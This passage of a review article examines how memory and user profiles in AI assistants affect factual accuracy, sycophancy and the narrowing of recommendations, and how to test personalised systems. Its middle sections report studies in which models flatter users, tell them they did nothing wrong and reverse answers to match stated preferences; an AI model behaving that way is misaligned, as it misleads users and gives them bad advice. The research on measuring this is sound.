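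Three small models from 2024 answered only 8.8 to 40.4 per cent of the factual questions correctly across four ways of supplying the history. In a further test, accuracy fell as the system included more of the history.

These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, both because of the choice of questions and because the models were prompted to base their answers on the chat history or a summary of it. A model that followed this instruction literally might reply that the history doesn't mention the subject, which would count as wrong. A company that wants its assistant to answer general questions would presumably give it more flexible instructions.

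### How personal information interferes, and a remedy

A model processes its context in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Sun and colleagues compare the hidden state *h* for question *x* with and without the user's data *u*:

*v* = *h*(*x*, *u*) − *h*(*x*)

The user's data shifts the model's internal state, which is a list of numbers, by an amount *v*. One theory is that some direction in the space of possible states carries factual knowledge, and that *v* is usually not perpendicular to it. Suppose the state has only two numbers, and the first represents how strongly the model favours the correct answer. Without the user's data, the state is (3, 1). A shift of (0, 2) gives (3, 3), which leaves the first number unchanged. A shift of (−2, 2) gives (1, 3), which lowers the first number, so the model may now prefer another answer.

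In one model, adding the history changed the final hidden states more when the personalised answer was wrong than when it was right. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a wrong answer contains different words from a right one and would produce different hidden states whatever the cause of the error.

The remedy changes the hidden state while the model is writing, a technique known as activation steering. It has three steps:

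1. Find the layer where the history most affects the probability of the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 25.
2. Train a simple classifier on hidden states from that layer to estimate the probability that the history is distorting a factual answer.
3. Adjust the state according to that estimate.

Sun and colleagues tried three adjustments. Hard steering subtracts *v* whenever the estimated risk passes a threshold, which removes the effect of the history at that layer. Soft steering pushes the state towards the average pattern for factual questions when the risk is above one half, and towards the pattern for personal questions when it is below. Mixed steering is soft at low risk and hard at high risk. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on factual questions, then on personal ones, when the system retrieved past conversations.

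| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8.8% / 35.6% | 40.4% / 35.6% | 30.0% / 38.8% |
| Soft | 31.2% / 36.0% | 43.6% / 35.2% | 32.8% / 37.6% |
| Hard | 80.8% / 25.6% | 80.8% / 31.6% | 80.8% / 34.0% |
| Mixed | 80.4% / 34.8% | 79.2% / 33.6% | 80.0% / 36.0% |

Mixed steering recovered most of the lost factual accuracy and lowered scores on personal questions by at most 3.6 points across the twelve combinations of model and method. But soft steering, the version that relies on a factual direction, gained less than six points in eleven of the twelve. Most of mixed steering's improvement came from cancelling the history's effect, which is close to answering the question without the history. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a system can tell when to ignore the history more strongly than it supports the theory about directions.

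The classifier's task may also have been easy. PFQABench contains questions about the user's own past and questions about the wider world, and a classifier could probably tell them apart without the history. The vitamin question is harder to classify, since the facts are general but the user's diet determines which of them are useful. Steering also requires access to the model's hidden states, so outside developers can't apply it to a closed model such as ChatGPT.

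Okite and colleagues offer a simpler method that needs no such access. One model answers the question without seeing the user's preferences, and a second rewrites the answer to fit them. For Llama 3 70B, this cut the share of answers that were wrong or didn't follow the preference from 9.0 to 6.5 per cent, and for Mixtral 8x7B from 26.1 to 18.9 per cent. The method suits preferences about presentation, such as short answers. If the correct answer depends on the user's medical history, the first model will lack that information.

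### What simulated pupils can show

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a personalised assistant passes its mistakes on to someone learning from it. The pupils were two very small language models, with one and three billion parameters, and the teachers were four larger models. The test used 100 questions that the pupil couldn't answer on its own. The pupil talked to the teacher until it had nothing more to ask, then answered using only the conversation.

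Across the eight teacher-pupil pairs, pupils were on average 10.5 per cent less accurate when their teachers were personalised than when their teachers had no user history. Mixed steering improved the accuracy of the personalised teachers' pupils by 7.0 per cent.

However, the two kinds of teacher received different instructions. The ordinary teacher had to explain the answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalised teacher had to answer concisely on the basis of the chat history. A short explanation may well teach a small model less than a detailed one, so the 10.5 per cent combines the effects of the history and the instructions.

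Even with identical instructions, a simulated pupil could show only whether a teacher's mistake persists through a conversation with somebody who can't check it. A person might notice that an answer contradicts something they know, look it up, or forget it by the next day. People are also likely to trust some teachers more than others, which a simulated pupil with no history of its own can't reproduce.

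In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 real people to assistants with or without personalisation for five days of conversations about relationships. Participants' views of the assistant's competence and usefulness changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalised. The trial didn't test factual learning, so the claim that personalisation makes people learn false things still rests on the simulation.

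### When the assistant remembers a mistaken belief

An assistant can accurately record that a user believes something false. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who was taught at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. If the user later asks whether the wall is visible from space, the assistant should treat the memory as information about the user, not as evidence about the wall.

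In a preliminary experiment, researchers asked three models factual questions with and without a memory pointing to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell the most with the memory, from 56.1 to 40.2 per cent, and the share of its answers that followed the user's mistake rose from 24.3 to 52.3 per cent. The memories were deliberately misleading, so the experiment shows how easily a false belief can mislead a model, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

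Giving the model the whole conversation didn't solve the problem. In the main test, Qwen3-8B answered 49.1 per cent of the factual questions correctly without memory and 30.6 per cent with the full dialogue. But MemBubble found that a full history had little effect on the variety of answers. The results probably differ because of the length and content of the histories, since Xiang and colleagues wrote theirs to include the misleading belief.

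Summarising a conversation can make a model more likely to agree with a user's misconceptions. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three memory systems with conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. Sycophancy rates were up to 40 per cent higher than when the model had the conversation itself in its context. They mainly blame the extraction step, which kept short statements of the user's misconception and dropped the material that corrected it.

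### Agreeing with users and mirroring their politics

The best evidence from real conversations comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and Penn State. They asked US college students to use a chatbot for two weeks as they would normally use an assistant, and analysed data from 38 of them, who made an average of 90 queries each. The study distinguishes agreement sycophancy, which is telling users what flatters them, from perspective sycophancy, which is presenting a subject from their point of view.

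To measure agreement, Jain and colleagues took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person behaved badly in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The researchers compared answers written without context, with the student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile that a model had written from that history. The changes are in percentage points.

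| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

The memory profile had the largest effect in three of the five models, although it contained less information than the conversations. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. The GPT-5.1 result shows that the increase isn't inevitable.

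Agreement also rose when the researchers added unrelated conversations with no information about the user. It rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Some of the effect of the students' own conversations may therefore come from the extra text rather than from what the model learned about them. Testing with a placebo memory would help separate these two causes.

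The results for politics were different. Students rated how closely a model's explanations of ten policy topics matched their views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Giving the model their conversation history made no clear difference on average. The match improved only when the model could accurately infer a student's politics, and those ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher than ratings from students whose views it couldn't infer. This is consistent with Hagar's finding that models didn't shift their news sources for users whose memory mentioned only a job. Jain and colleagues tested political mirroring in only two models, and only with full conversations, so the effect of a memory profile on it is unknown.

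The two kinds of sycophancy cause different problems. An assistant that tells someone they did nothing wrong may be giving bad advice. An explanation of a tax policy that suits a conservative reader may be accurate in every sentence but leave out the arguments against the policy. That omission is closer to narrowing than to a factual error.

### Reversing the user's preference

PRISK tested perspective sycophancy with questions such as how to evaluate Hegel's place in the history of philosophy. One invented user was a pragmatist who found German idealism deliberately obscure. GPT-5.4 answered that Hegel's reputation was partly inflated, and added that it was basing its answer on the user's stated preference.

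Wang and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100, where a higher score means less sycophancy. The average over 13 models was 86.9 without user data, 67.3 with retrieved conversations, 30.9 with a profile and 25.3 with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 55.1 to 0.9 when it received the profile. (The paper's text attributes this fall to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which actually went from 99.8 to 59.5.)

The scores without user data vary widely, which is a reason for caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 49.0 without user data, even though a model that doesn't know the user's preference can't deliberately lean towards it. Either the judge was sometimes responding to something else, or the score also includes the separate test of whether models excuse users who behaved badly.

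A further test gives clearer evidence that the preference itself drives the answers. Wang and colleagues reversed the stated preference, so that a user who had favoured one school of thought now favoured its rival, and 94.8 per cent of the answers reversed too. They describe this test alongside an analysis of 1,000 questions that had already drawn sycophantic answers. If the test used the same questions, the 94.8 per cent applies only to cases where the model had already been sycophantic.

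As with PRISK's factual questions, people rated the answers written with a profile slightly higher, at 4.1 out of 5 on average against 3.9 without user data. Asking GPT-5.4 mini to consider first whether it needed the user's data raised its score with both kinds of data from 20.3 to 48.0, still far below the 99.5 it achieved without any.

### Smaller losses, and gains

The losses are much smaller on ordinary factual questions. PRISK also includes adapted versions of three standard tests, of school mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge, whose answers don't depend on who is asking. Adding a profile lowered accuracy on these by at most 4.3 points. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) had already found that a model's performance changes with the user's identity.

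Okite and colleagues found a breakage rate of 5 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest models in their study, and 26 per cent for the much smaller Mistral 7B. The preferences behind these figures were relevant to the question, such as a liking for brief answers, which can make a model skip steps needed to solve a difficult problem. Adding irrelevant preferences made little difference to breakage for most models. A strong model will therefore probably answer most general questions just as well with a few unrelated facts in its context.

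A profile can also make answers more accurate. "Who is the prime minister?" has different answers for users in Canada and India, and an assistant that doesn't know where the user lives has to guess or ask. Medical answers can also depend on personal facts. *ColaBench* (2026) describes two memory methods that led an assistant to the same document about when a treatment is unsafe. With one method, the assistant wrongly said it had no record of the user having cancer treatment. The other method had kept the user's cancer history, and the assistant took it into account in its answer.

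In the 136 tasks where both methods found the right document, the method that kept more of the user's circumstances was right 90.4 per cent of the time, against 86.0 per cent for the other. The difference is six tasks, which is modest evidence. The comparison is also between two kinds of memory, and an assistant with no memory might have done worse than either. In another case, both methods made the mistake of telling a user who took prescription pain medicine that they took opioids, which the stored summary didn't say.

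*HEART-Bench* (2026) found a larger gain on questions about what a particular character would decide. Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the expert answer 64.9 per cent of the time when given only retrieved memories of the character's life, and 77.7 per cent when also given a profile. This shows that a profile helps a model understand a person, but not that it improves the model's knowledge of the world.

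Whether a profile raises accuracy overall depends on the mixture of questions. Suppose it lowers accuracy by 4 points on general questions and raises it by 36 points on questions whose answers depend on the user. If *a* is the share of questions that depend on the user, the change in accuracy is

36*a* − 4(1 − *a*) = 40*a* − 4

The gains and losses cancel out when *a* is 0.1, or one question in ten. Someone who mostly asks about their own health or legal position would get better answers with this profile, while a student revising for a history exam would get slightly worse ones. An assistant could keep the gain and avoid most of the loss by using the profile only for questions that need it.

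## What repeated use does to the profile and the user

A test that compares answers with and without a profile treats the profile as fixed, but in real use the assistant keeps adding to it, partly based on how the user responded to earlier answers. Suppose AI Mode suggests five vegan cafés and the user books a table at one. If the user has connected Gmail, the booking confirmation becomes evidence that they like vegan cafés, even though they may have seen no other kind. The next search can draw on that evidence, and the user again picks from what it returns, which creates a feedback loop between the profile and the user's choices.

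### A simple model of the loop

Suppose there are two kinds of option, the kind the user prefers and everything else, and 60 per cent of the evidence in the profile points to the preferred kind. The odds are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. In each round the system shows options in these proportions:

odds of showing the preferred kind = (odds in the profile)^*a*

The user accepts whatever appears, so the proportions shown become the new profile. The exponent *a* sets how strongly the system favours what is already in the profile. At *a* = 1, it shows the two kinds in the same proportions as the profile. Above 1 it exaggerates the preference, and below 1 it moves the proportions closer to equal. An assistant that names one restaurant and always picks the most likely kind behaves as if *a* were infinite, even though picking the most likely kind is sensible for a single suggestion.

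With *a* = 1.5, the odds after one round are 1.5^1.5 = 1.84, or a share of 65 per cent. Each later round raises the previous odds to the power 1.5. The last column of the table assumes instead that half of each round's new evidence comes from choices the user makes elsewhere, and that 60 per cent of those choices favour the preferred kind.

| Round | Share shown, *a* = 1 | Share shown, *a* = 1.5 | Share shown, *a* = 1.5, half the evidence from elsewhere |
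|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 60% | 71% | 68% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 60% | 89% | 72% |
| 5 | 60% | 96% | 73% |

The value 1.5 is an illustration and does not come from measuring any product. The model also makes three assumptions, and the result changes a good deal when any of them fails.

The calculation assumes that the user accepts what the system shows. If the user accepted the less familiar kind about 22 per cent more readily than the preferred kind, this would cancel the exaggeration at *a* = 1.5, and the share in the profile would stay at 60 per cent. A user who accepts the preferred kind more readily can narrow the results even if the system does not exaggerate the preference. With *a* = 1 and a user who accepts the preferred kind 22 per cent more readily, the share reaches 81 per cent after five rounds.

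It also assumes that tastes do not change. If the user stopped liking the preferred kind after the fifth round, only 4 per cent of the items shown would be alternatives, and just over a third of ten-item lists would include at least one. The user would have little chance to reveal the change by choosing differently. Tastes can also move towards what the system shows. The profile then becomes accurate because it has changed the user's tastes, and a measure based on the user's present needs would show no loss.

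The third assumption is that all the evidence comes from inside the system. If half of it comes from elsewhere, the share shown levels off at about 75 per cent instead of approaching 100. An assistant that learns only from its own conversations therefore runs a greater risk than one that also learns from purchases the user made without it, provided the second assistant can tell the two kinds of evidence apart.

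A written profile has no percentages, so when an assistant summarises a 60 per cent preference as "prefers vegan restaurants", the 60 per cent is lost in one step. This could have the same effect as a high value of *a*.

### Simulated shoppers

Researchers can simulate the whole loop by having a language model play the user. The simulation by Yang and colleagues started from the review histories of real Amazon customers, 4,905 for office products and 19,412 for toys and games. A language model turned each history into a first-person profile of the customer's interests, habits and reasons for buying, and another model, Qwen3-8B, played the customer. In each of 15 rounds, a recommender offered five products, the simulated customer chose one based on the profile and recent choices, and the recommender retrained on everybody's choices. Every five rounds, the simulation updated each profile with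 the simulated customer's choices.

Two of the four recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, were the older kind, which scores each product separately. The other two, TIGER and OneRec, were generative. They give each product a short code that runs from broad groups to finer ones, and recommend a product by generating its code piece by piece.

Yang and colleagues measured narrowing for each customer by the entropy of the product categories in the five offers. Entropy fell over the 15 rounds in most cases, at first fastest for the older recommenders. The one clear exception was OneRec on toys, where entropy at the finest category level stayed about 50 per cent above its starting value. They also measured how similar customers' offers became, using the average Jaccard index between pairs of customers. These are the values in the last round.

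| Recommender | Type | Office products | Toys and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Older | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Older | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 |

The generative recommenders kept customers' offers more distinct on office products, but on toys OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four. All four also concentrated their offers on fewer products as the rounds went on. On office products the Gini coefficient ended between 0.966 and 0.993, so a few products made up nearly all the offers.

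Counting products would miss some of the narrowing that is visible in the codes. For TIGER on office products, the ten most common opening codes accounted for 27 per cent of offers in the first round and 87 per cent in the last. The recommender still varied the products within the groups these codes represent, but it drew on far fewer groups. Larger models narrowed less, at least on toys, where the 3-billion-parameter version of OneRec still used 129 of 256 possible opening codes at the end and the 0.5-billion-parameter version used 63.

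The profiles in this simulation belong to the simulated customers, and none of the recommenders reads a written user profile, so the study is only indirect evidence about assistants. It also compares the recommenders only with one another, not with customers choosing without a recommender, so it cannot show how much of the fall in entropy came from the customers' own choices.

### Invented attributes that persist

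In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) studied a loop in which a language model writes user profiles. They took records of real people's ratings and reviews of films, books and local businesses, split the later part of each record into five periods, and retrained the system after each period. In one version, GPT-4o wrote a profile of every user from their history, including guesses about age, gender and occupation.

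The film data included users' real details, so Park and colleagues could check the guesses. Occupation was wrong for 93 per cent of users, age for 74 per cent and gender for 25 per cent. GPT-4o described many people as film critics, a job that does not appear in the data. A list of films someone has rated contains little information about their job, so the mistake was mostly in guessing at all. When GPT-4o wrote the same profile twice, it gave a different age or favourite director about 21 per cent of the time, and a different occupation 15 per cent of the time. Since nearly all the occupations were wrong, it was mostly repeating the same mistake, which comparing the two profiles would not have revealed.

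After five periods, the error rate for occupation was still above 93 per cent. The share of users profiled as male rose from 85.9 to 86.8 per cent for films and fell from 12.4 to 11.9 per cent for books, so both imbalances grew slightly. Park and colleagues describe the risks as persisting and accumulating, but the figures for the invented attributes support persistence much better than accumulation. The systems' preference for popular items, however, did grow over the five periods.

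In another version, a language model chose the recommendations directly from each user's history, and the simulation by default recorded every recommendation as consumed. For 86 to 92 per cent of users, the history entry that the model weighted most heavily was one of the system's own earlier recommendations. When Park and colleagues replaced half of the recommendations with items the users had actually gone on to consume, the figure fell to between 45 and 65 per cent. A model that favours recent entries whatever their origin would produce roughly that result, so it may not be evidence that the model favours machine-made choices in particular. In a closed loop the practical effect is the same, because all the recent entries come from the system.

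Real choices also improved the recommendations. Recall is the share of the items a user went on to consume that the system had listed. On the film data, recall fell by up to 6 per cent over the five periods when the system learned only from its own output, but rose by 24 per cent when half of the new entries were real choices. The errors and the bias towards popular items remained in the mixed version, generally at lower levels. This agrees with the last column of the model's table, where outside evidence reduces the damage but doesn't remove it.

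### How far simulated users can stand in for people

By default, EchoTrace doesn't simulate choices. It keeps the number of items each person consumed in each period but replaces the items with recommendations, so every user accepts everything. Park and colleagues call this a stress test rather than a picture of normal use. Simulated shoppers do choose, but they have to take one of the five products on offer. They can't leave, buy from another shop or look for something the recommender didn't show.

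Simulated shoppers are also unusually consistent. Yang and colleagues set Qwen3-8B to give the same reply to the same input every time, whereas the people who compared answers with and without memory often changed their minds within days. Simulated shoppers also don't have a baby, change jobs or get bored unless the model happens to generate such a change. Yang and colleagues ran each setting once and did not check the simulated choices against those of real customers. They advise against treating the size of the narrowing as a real-world estimate.

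Simulations are still useful for comparing systems under identical conditions, which would be difficult with people because each system changes what its users do next. They test how a system responds to user behavior, but studying how that behavior changes in turn requires real users.

### How people narrow their own searches

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants on how people's beliefs shape their searches. No system in these studies had a profile of its users. Leung got the idea while looking for cold medicine, according to *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble* (Dolan, 2025). A search for side effects gave much more alarming results than a search for the best medicine for cold symptoms.

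In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on a subject, such as whether caffeine is healthy, and wrote a search term to learn more. Between 9 and 34 per cent of the terms leaned in one direction, depending on the subject. People's beliefs weakly predicted the lean, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation rose to 0.34 when people chose a food or drink they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent of that group said they wanted to confirm what they already believed.

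The wording of a search affected what people learned. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the subject. When other participants saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ, so the results, not the phrases, caused the change. Answers from ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, also moved people's beliefs in opposite directions, although each answer mentioned the opposing view.

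These experiments gave people strongly slanted search terms, which most people don't write for themselves. A study of 751 people comes closer to ordinary searching. Half used their own search terms about caffeine, and the other half all searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search was associated with a difference of 0.64 points afterwards among people who used their own terms, and 0.55 among the others. The broader search weakened the link between earlier and later beliefs, but most of it remained. The slant of people's own search terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64.

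Asking people to do a second search left their beliefs about as closely tied to their earlier ones as a single search did. But asking people beforehand to consider what the opposite search term might have shown them roughly halved the gap between the two groups, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

Changing the system worked better. In one experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a balanced answer with several perspectives. People who got the balanced answer ended with more positive beliefs, averaging 3.98 against 3.40, and rated it just as useful and relevant. Both versions kept answers within about 250 words, which shows that an answer can be broader without being longer. The study measured changes in beliefs but did not test whether they became more accurate.

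Leung and Urminsky also found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing sometimes broadened a query without being asked, rewriting "nuclear energy is good" as "nuclear energy pros and cons". It didn't do this consistently, and slanted questions about caffeine still changed people's beliefs. But the example shows that query rewriting, where a profile can add "vegan", can also remove a slant the user put in.

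A profile could also carry a slant from old questions into new ones. Suppose someone has asked several times whether coffee is bad for them, and the assistant stores "worried about caffeine". A later, neutral question about caffeine might then become a search for its risks. The experiments didn't test this, but they show how such a search would likely affect the person's beliefs.

Broader results don't always help. Someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours doesn't need its height, and on a subject with a lot of false material online, a broader search may return more of it. Leung also expects broader results to have less effect on political beliefs that form part of a person's identity. Searching with a purpose doesn't always entrench beliefs. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* describes an experiment in which searching reduced belief in misinformation on average, whatever goal the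 researchers gave people. Belief fell most among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to search with a particular conclusion in mind, but their feelings towards South Korea and the Korean minority in Japan became more negative.

### Searching by chat without a profile

An AI chat can narrow a search even when the system has no information about the user. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to find an event they wanted to attend from about 4,000 listed on Ticketmaster. Some used menus and a search box, some used an AI chat, and some had both. One participant in twenty received either money or a ticket to their chosen event, which gave participants a reason to choose carefully.

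| | Menus | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event types searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for something not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Average time spent searching | 2.75 min | 3.57 min | 2.91 min |

The three types were music, sports, and arts and theatre. Chat users rarely looked beyond one, presumably because no menu showed them the others. One person asked for food events, which the catalogue didn't include. All three groups searched the same events, and three different OpenAI models gave similar results, so the blank chat box seems to have caused the difference.

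Part of the gap in the first row may matter less than it seems, because clicking on a menu takes almost no effort, while asking a new chat question takes more. The difference in value between chat and menus was not statistically clear overall, but it was large among the 35 per cent of participants who began with no particular event in mind. Among them, chat users valued their choice at about $16 less than menu users and $21 less than people with both. People who wanted a specific artist or team did just as well with chat. This matches the pattern for profiles, which do the most harm when the question is open.

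Each participant used the system once, and regular users may learn to ask better questions. An assistant with a memory could even help by suggesting theatre to someone who enjoyed a play last year but forgot to mention it.

### Recommendations and political beliefs

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiments on recommendations and beliefs. The four experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, showed 8,883 people YouTube videos on a website that looked like YouTube and took its recommendations from the real one. In three of them, people watched an opening video and then chose what to watch next from four suggestions, up to a total of five videos. In one version, three of the suggestions were from the same political side as the video they had just watched and one was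 from the other side. The other version offered two from each side.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their views of the issue, their hostility to the other party or their trust in the media. A fourth experiment, which compared a series of videos of constant extremity with a series that became more extreme, also found little effect. The opening video did shift the attitudes of political moderates, so the method could detect a change in beliefs.

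People watched for 23 minutes on average in the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from years of viewing, or on a small number of susceptible people. The slanted recommendations were also based on the last video watched, with no stored profile. The experiments therefore show that half an hour of slanted recommendations rarely changes political views, but they provide little evidence about the effects of a profile that steers someone's news for years.

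Some studies on YouTube itself have similar findings. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent users in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. In another study, automated accounts copied the viewing histories of real people who had watched extremist videos and then switched to moderate ones. YouTube soon stopped recommending extremist material. According to *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024), Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of that study, concluded that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than YouTube's users usually do.

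Assistants may not drop old preferences the way YouTube does. A recommender that relies on recent viewing adjusts when the viewer's habits change, but a sentence in a written profile stays until something removes it. Models also often keep using an old preference when the history contains a newer one.

### How much comes from the user and how much from the system

Even without a profile, people narrow their own results to some extent through the words they search with and the options they think to ask for. The system adds to this. In the YouTube experiments, a slanted selection changed what people watched, and in Hagar's experiment, a sentence about a favourite publisher changed which news sources an assistant cited. In the Facebook research that Liu and colleagues review, people saw a good deal of content from like-minded sources, and the algorithm caused some, but less than half, of this.

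With assistants, the user's preference and the system's bias reinforce each other, so no single percentage can divide responsibility between them. In the simple model, a user who favours the preferred kind by 22 per cent takes five rounds to reach a share of 81 per cent when the system is neutral. A system with *a* = 1.5 and a neutral user takes three rounds to reach 80 per cent. When both effects are present, the share reaches 81 per cent in two rounds. An assistant that writes its profile from the user's own remarks is likely to combine them, since it learns the user's leaning and then applies it to the next search.

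Changes in beliefs are harder to find than changes in what people see. Half an hour of slanted videos barely changed political views, while one page of search results about caffeine changed health beliefs and affected which drink students took home. Of the students who had searched for caffeine's benefits, 52 per cent chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36 per cent of those who had searched for its risks. People probably hold their views on gun control more firmly than their views on coffee. Narrowing by an assistant may therefore matter most for everyday questions about health, money and shopping, where people have weak opinions and act on what they read.

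Longer studies of people using an assistant with memory would settle more of this. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues lasted five days, and Jain and colleagues collected conversations for two weeks, whereas a profile grows over months or years. Neither study measured whether the range of suggestions shrank as the assistant learned more, so they can't show whether real use resembles the column of the table that climbs to 96 per cent or the one that levels off.

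## How to test a personalised system

A tester who wants to know whether an assistant's memory deprives users of useful options or correct answers can ask the same questions with memory on and off to see whether the answers differ. The tester needs more conditions to tell whether the content of the profile caused the difference. A record of each step shows whether options disappeared during the search or during the writing, and enough repetitions show whether two batches of answers from the same assistant with the same settings would have differed just as much.

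### Seven conditions

In a full test, the assistant answers every question several times under each of seven conditions, always in a new conversation. The examples here come from the vegan user's restaurant search.

| Condition | What the assistant has | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | The question alone | The starting point for the rest |
| Real profile | The profile as the system wrote it | Against no profile: the total effect of the profile |
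| Placebo memory | Irrelevant facts, such as the plants on the user's desk | Against no profile: the effect of having any memory at all |
| Another user's profile | A stranger's profile of similar length | Against the real profile: whether the answers suit this user in particular |
| Reversed preference | "Vegan" changed to "eats mostly meat" | Against the real profile: the effect of that one preference |
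| Raw history | The past conversations, with no summary | Against the real profile: the effect of summarising |
| Profile for the answer only | Nothing during the search, the profile during the writing | Against the real profile: the effect on the search |

The placebo should be about as long as the real profile. Hagar's houseplant memory was short because the memories he compared it with were short. A real profile can run to a page, and that much unrelated text can change answers by itself, as it did in the study of college students.

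A stranger's profile is a poor comparison if the stranger resembles the user. Hu and colleagues wrote instructions for inventing memories that contrast with a real user's. Each invented memory must differ from what the user said, and may contradict it, but it can't be absurd or just a rewording of it. A tester with only a few real profiles could use the same rules to invent profiles for comparison.

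To reverse a preference in a profile, the tester has to change every line that implies the old preference and leave the rest alone. If the tester reverses a stated preference for vegan food but leaves in the user's favourite vegan café, the assistant will receive contradictory evidence, and the test will measure how it handles contradictions.

The raw-history condition works best when only the summary varies. In MemBubble, Tan and colleagues had one model write all the stored memories and gave them to all six answering models, so differences between those models could not come from how the memories were written.

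### Finding where options disappear

For each run, the tester should save the search queries, the results, the answer and the sources it cited. This table uses invented data to track the Ethiopian restaurant across 100 runs of each condition.

| | No profile | Real profile | Profile for the answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries without the word "vegan" | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Search returned the restaurant | 90 | 30 | 90 |
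| Answer named the restaurant | 60 | 15 | 45 |

With the profile, the restaurant gets 45 fewer mentions. It loses 15 of them even when the search ignores the profile, and the other 30 because the search uses it. A developer who saw only the final answers might tell the model to consider a wider range of restaurants, but that would do little for the 70 runs in which the model never saw this one.

Hagar built TRACE to keep this kind of record. It logs the full context before each call to the model, every tool call, and which memories the system selected, reworded and inserted. It also lets a researcher separately vary what the memory contains, which parts the system retrieves for a question, how it words them, and where it puts them. Placement can matter because a fact in the model's standing instructions may affect its answer differently from the same fact in a file the model has to open.

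TRACE can also run the conditions in random order. If a company updates its model halfway through a test that runs one condition after another, the update will look like an effect of the profile.

### The audit of Google search

A model can give different answers to the same query, so the tester should run the real-profile condition twice. The difference between the two runs is the baseline, and a difference between conditions is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than the baseline.

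Anikó Hannak and colleagues used this idea to audit Google in a 2013 paper, which they extended in 2017 under the same title, *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. Two people can get different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. Google updates its index constantly, its data centres hold slightly different copies, and it tries out changes on some users. One search can also affect the next. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters", Google included results about the chain's shops in Hawaii. In another test, when two searches were less than ten minutes apart, only about seven of the ten results for the second matched those of a browser that had made only that search.

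They therefore waited 11 minutes between searches. All the accounts in an experiment searched for the same thing at the same time, through the same Google address and from neighbouring internet addresses. Each experiment also included two identical accounts, so any difference between them had to be noise.

For the first part of the audit, they recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. Each person's browser ran 80 searches through the researchers' server, which made the same searches at the same time from two nearly empty control accounts. On Google, real users' results differed from a control account's 11.7 percentage points more often than the two control accounts' results differed from each other. On Bing, the gap was 15.8 points. For example, if the two control accounts' results differed at 10 per cent of positions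 on the page, a real Google user's results would differ from a control account's at about 22 per cent.

The top results changed least. Much of the personalisation on Google involved location. People who searched for a shop saw branches in different places, even though all the searches reached Google from the same internet address.

In the second part, the researchers looked for the cause by creating accounts that differed in only one respect, such as age, gender, browser, location or search history. They compared the accounts' results on 120 queries a day for up to 30 days. Only location and being logged in made a measurable difference. The most direct test of search history used ten accounts, which each made 24 news searches a day and always clicked on one assigned news site. After 30 days, Google ranked those sites no higher for the accounts that had clicked on them.

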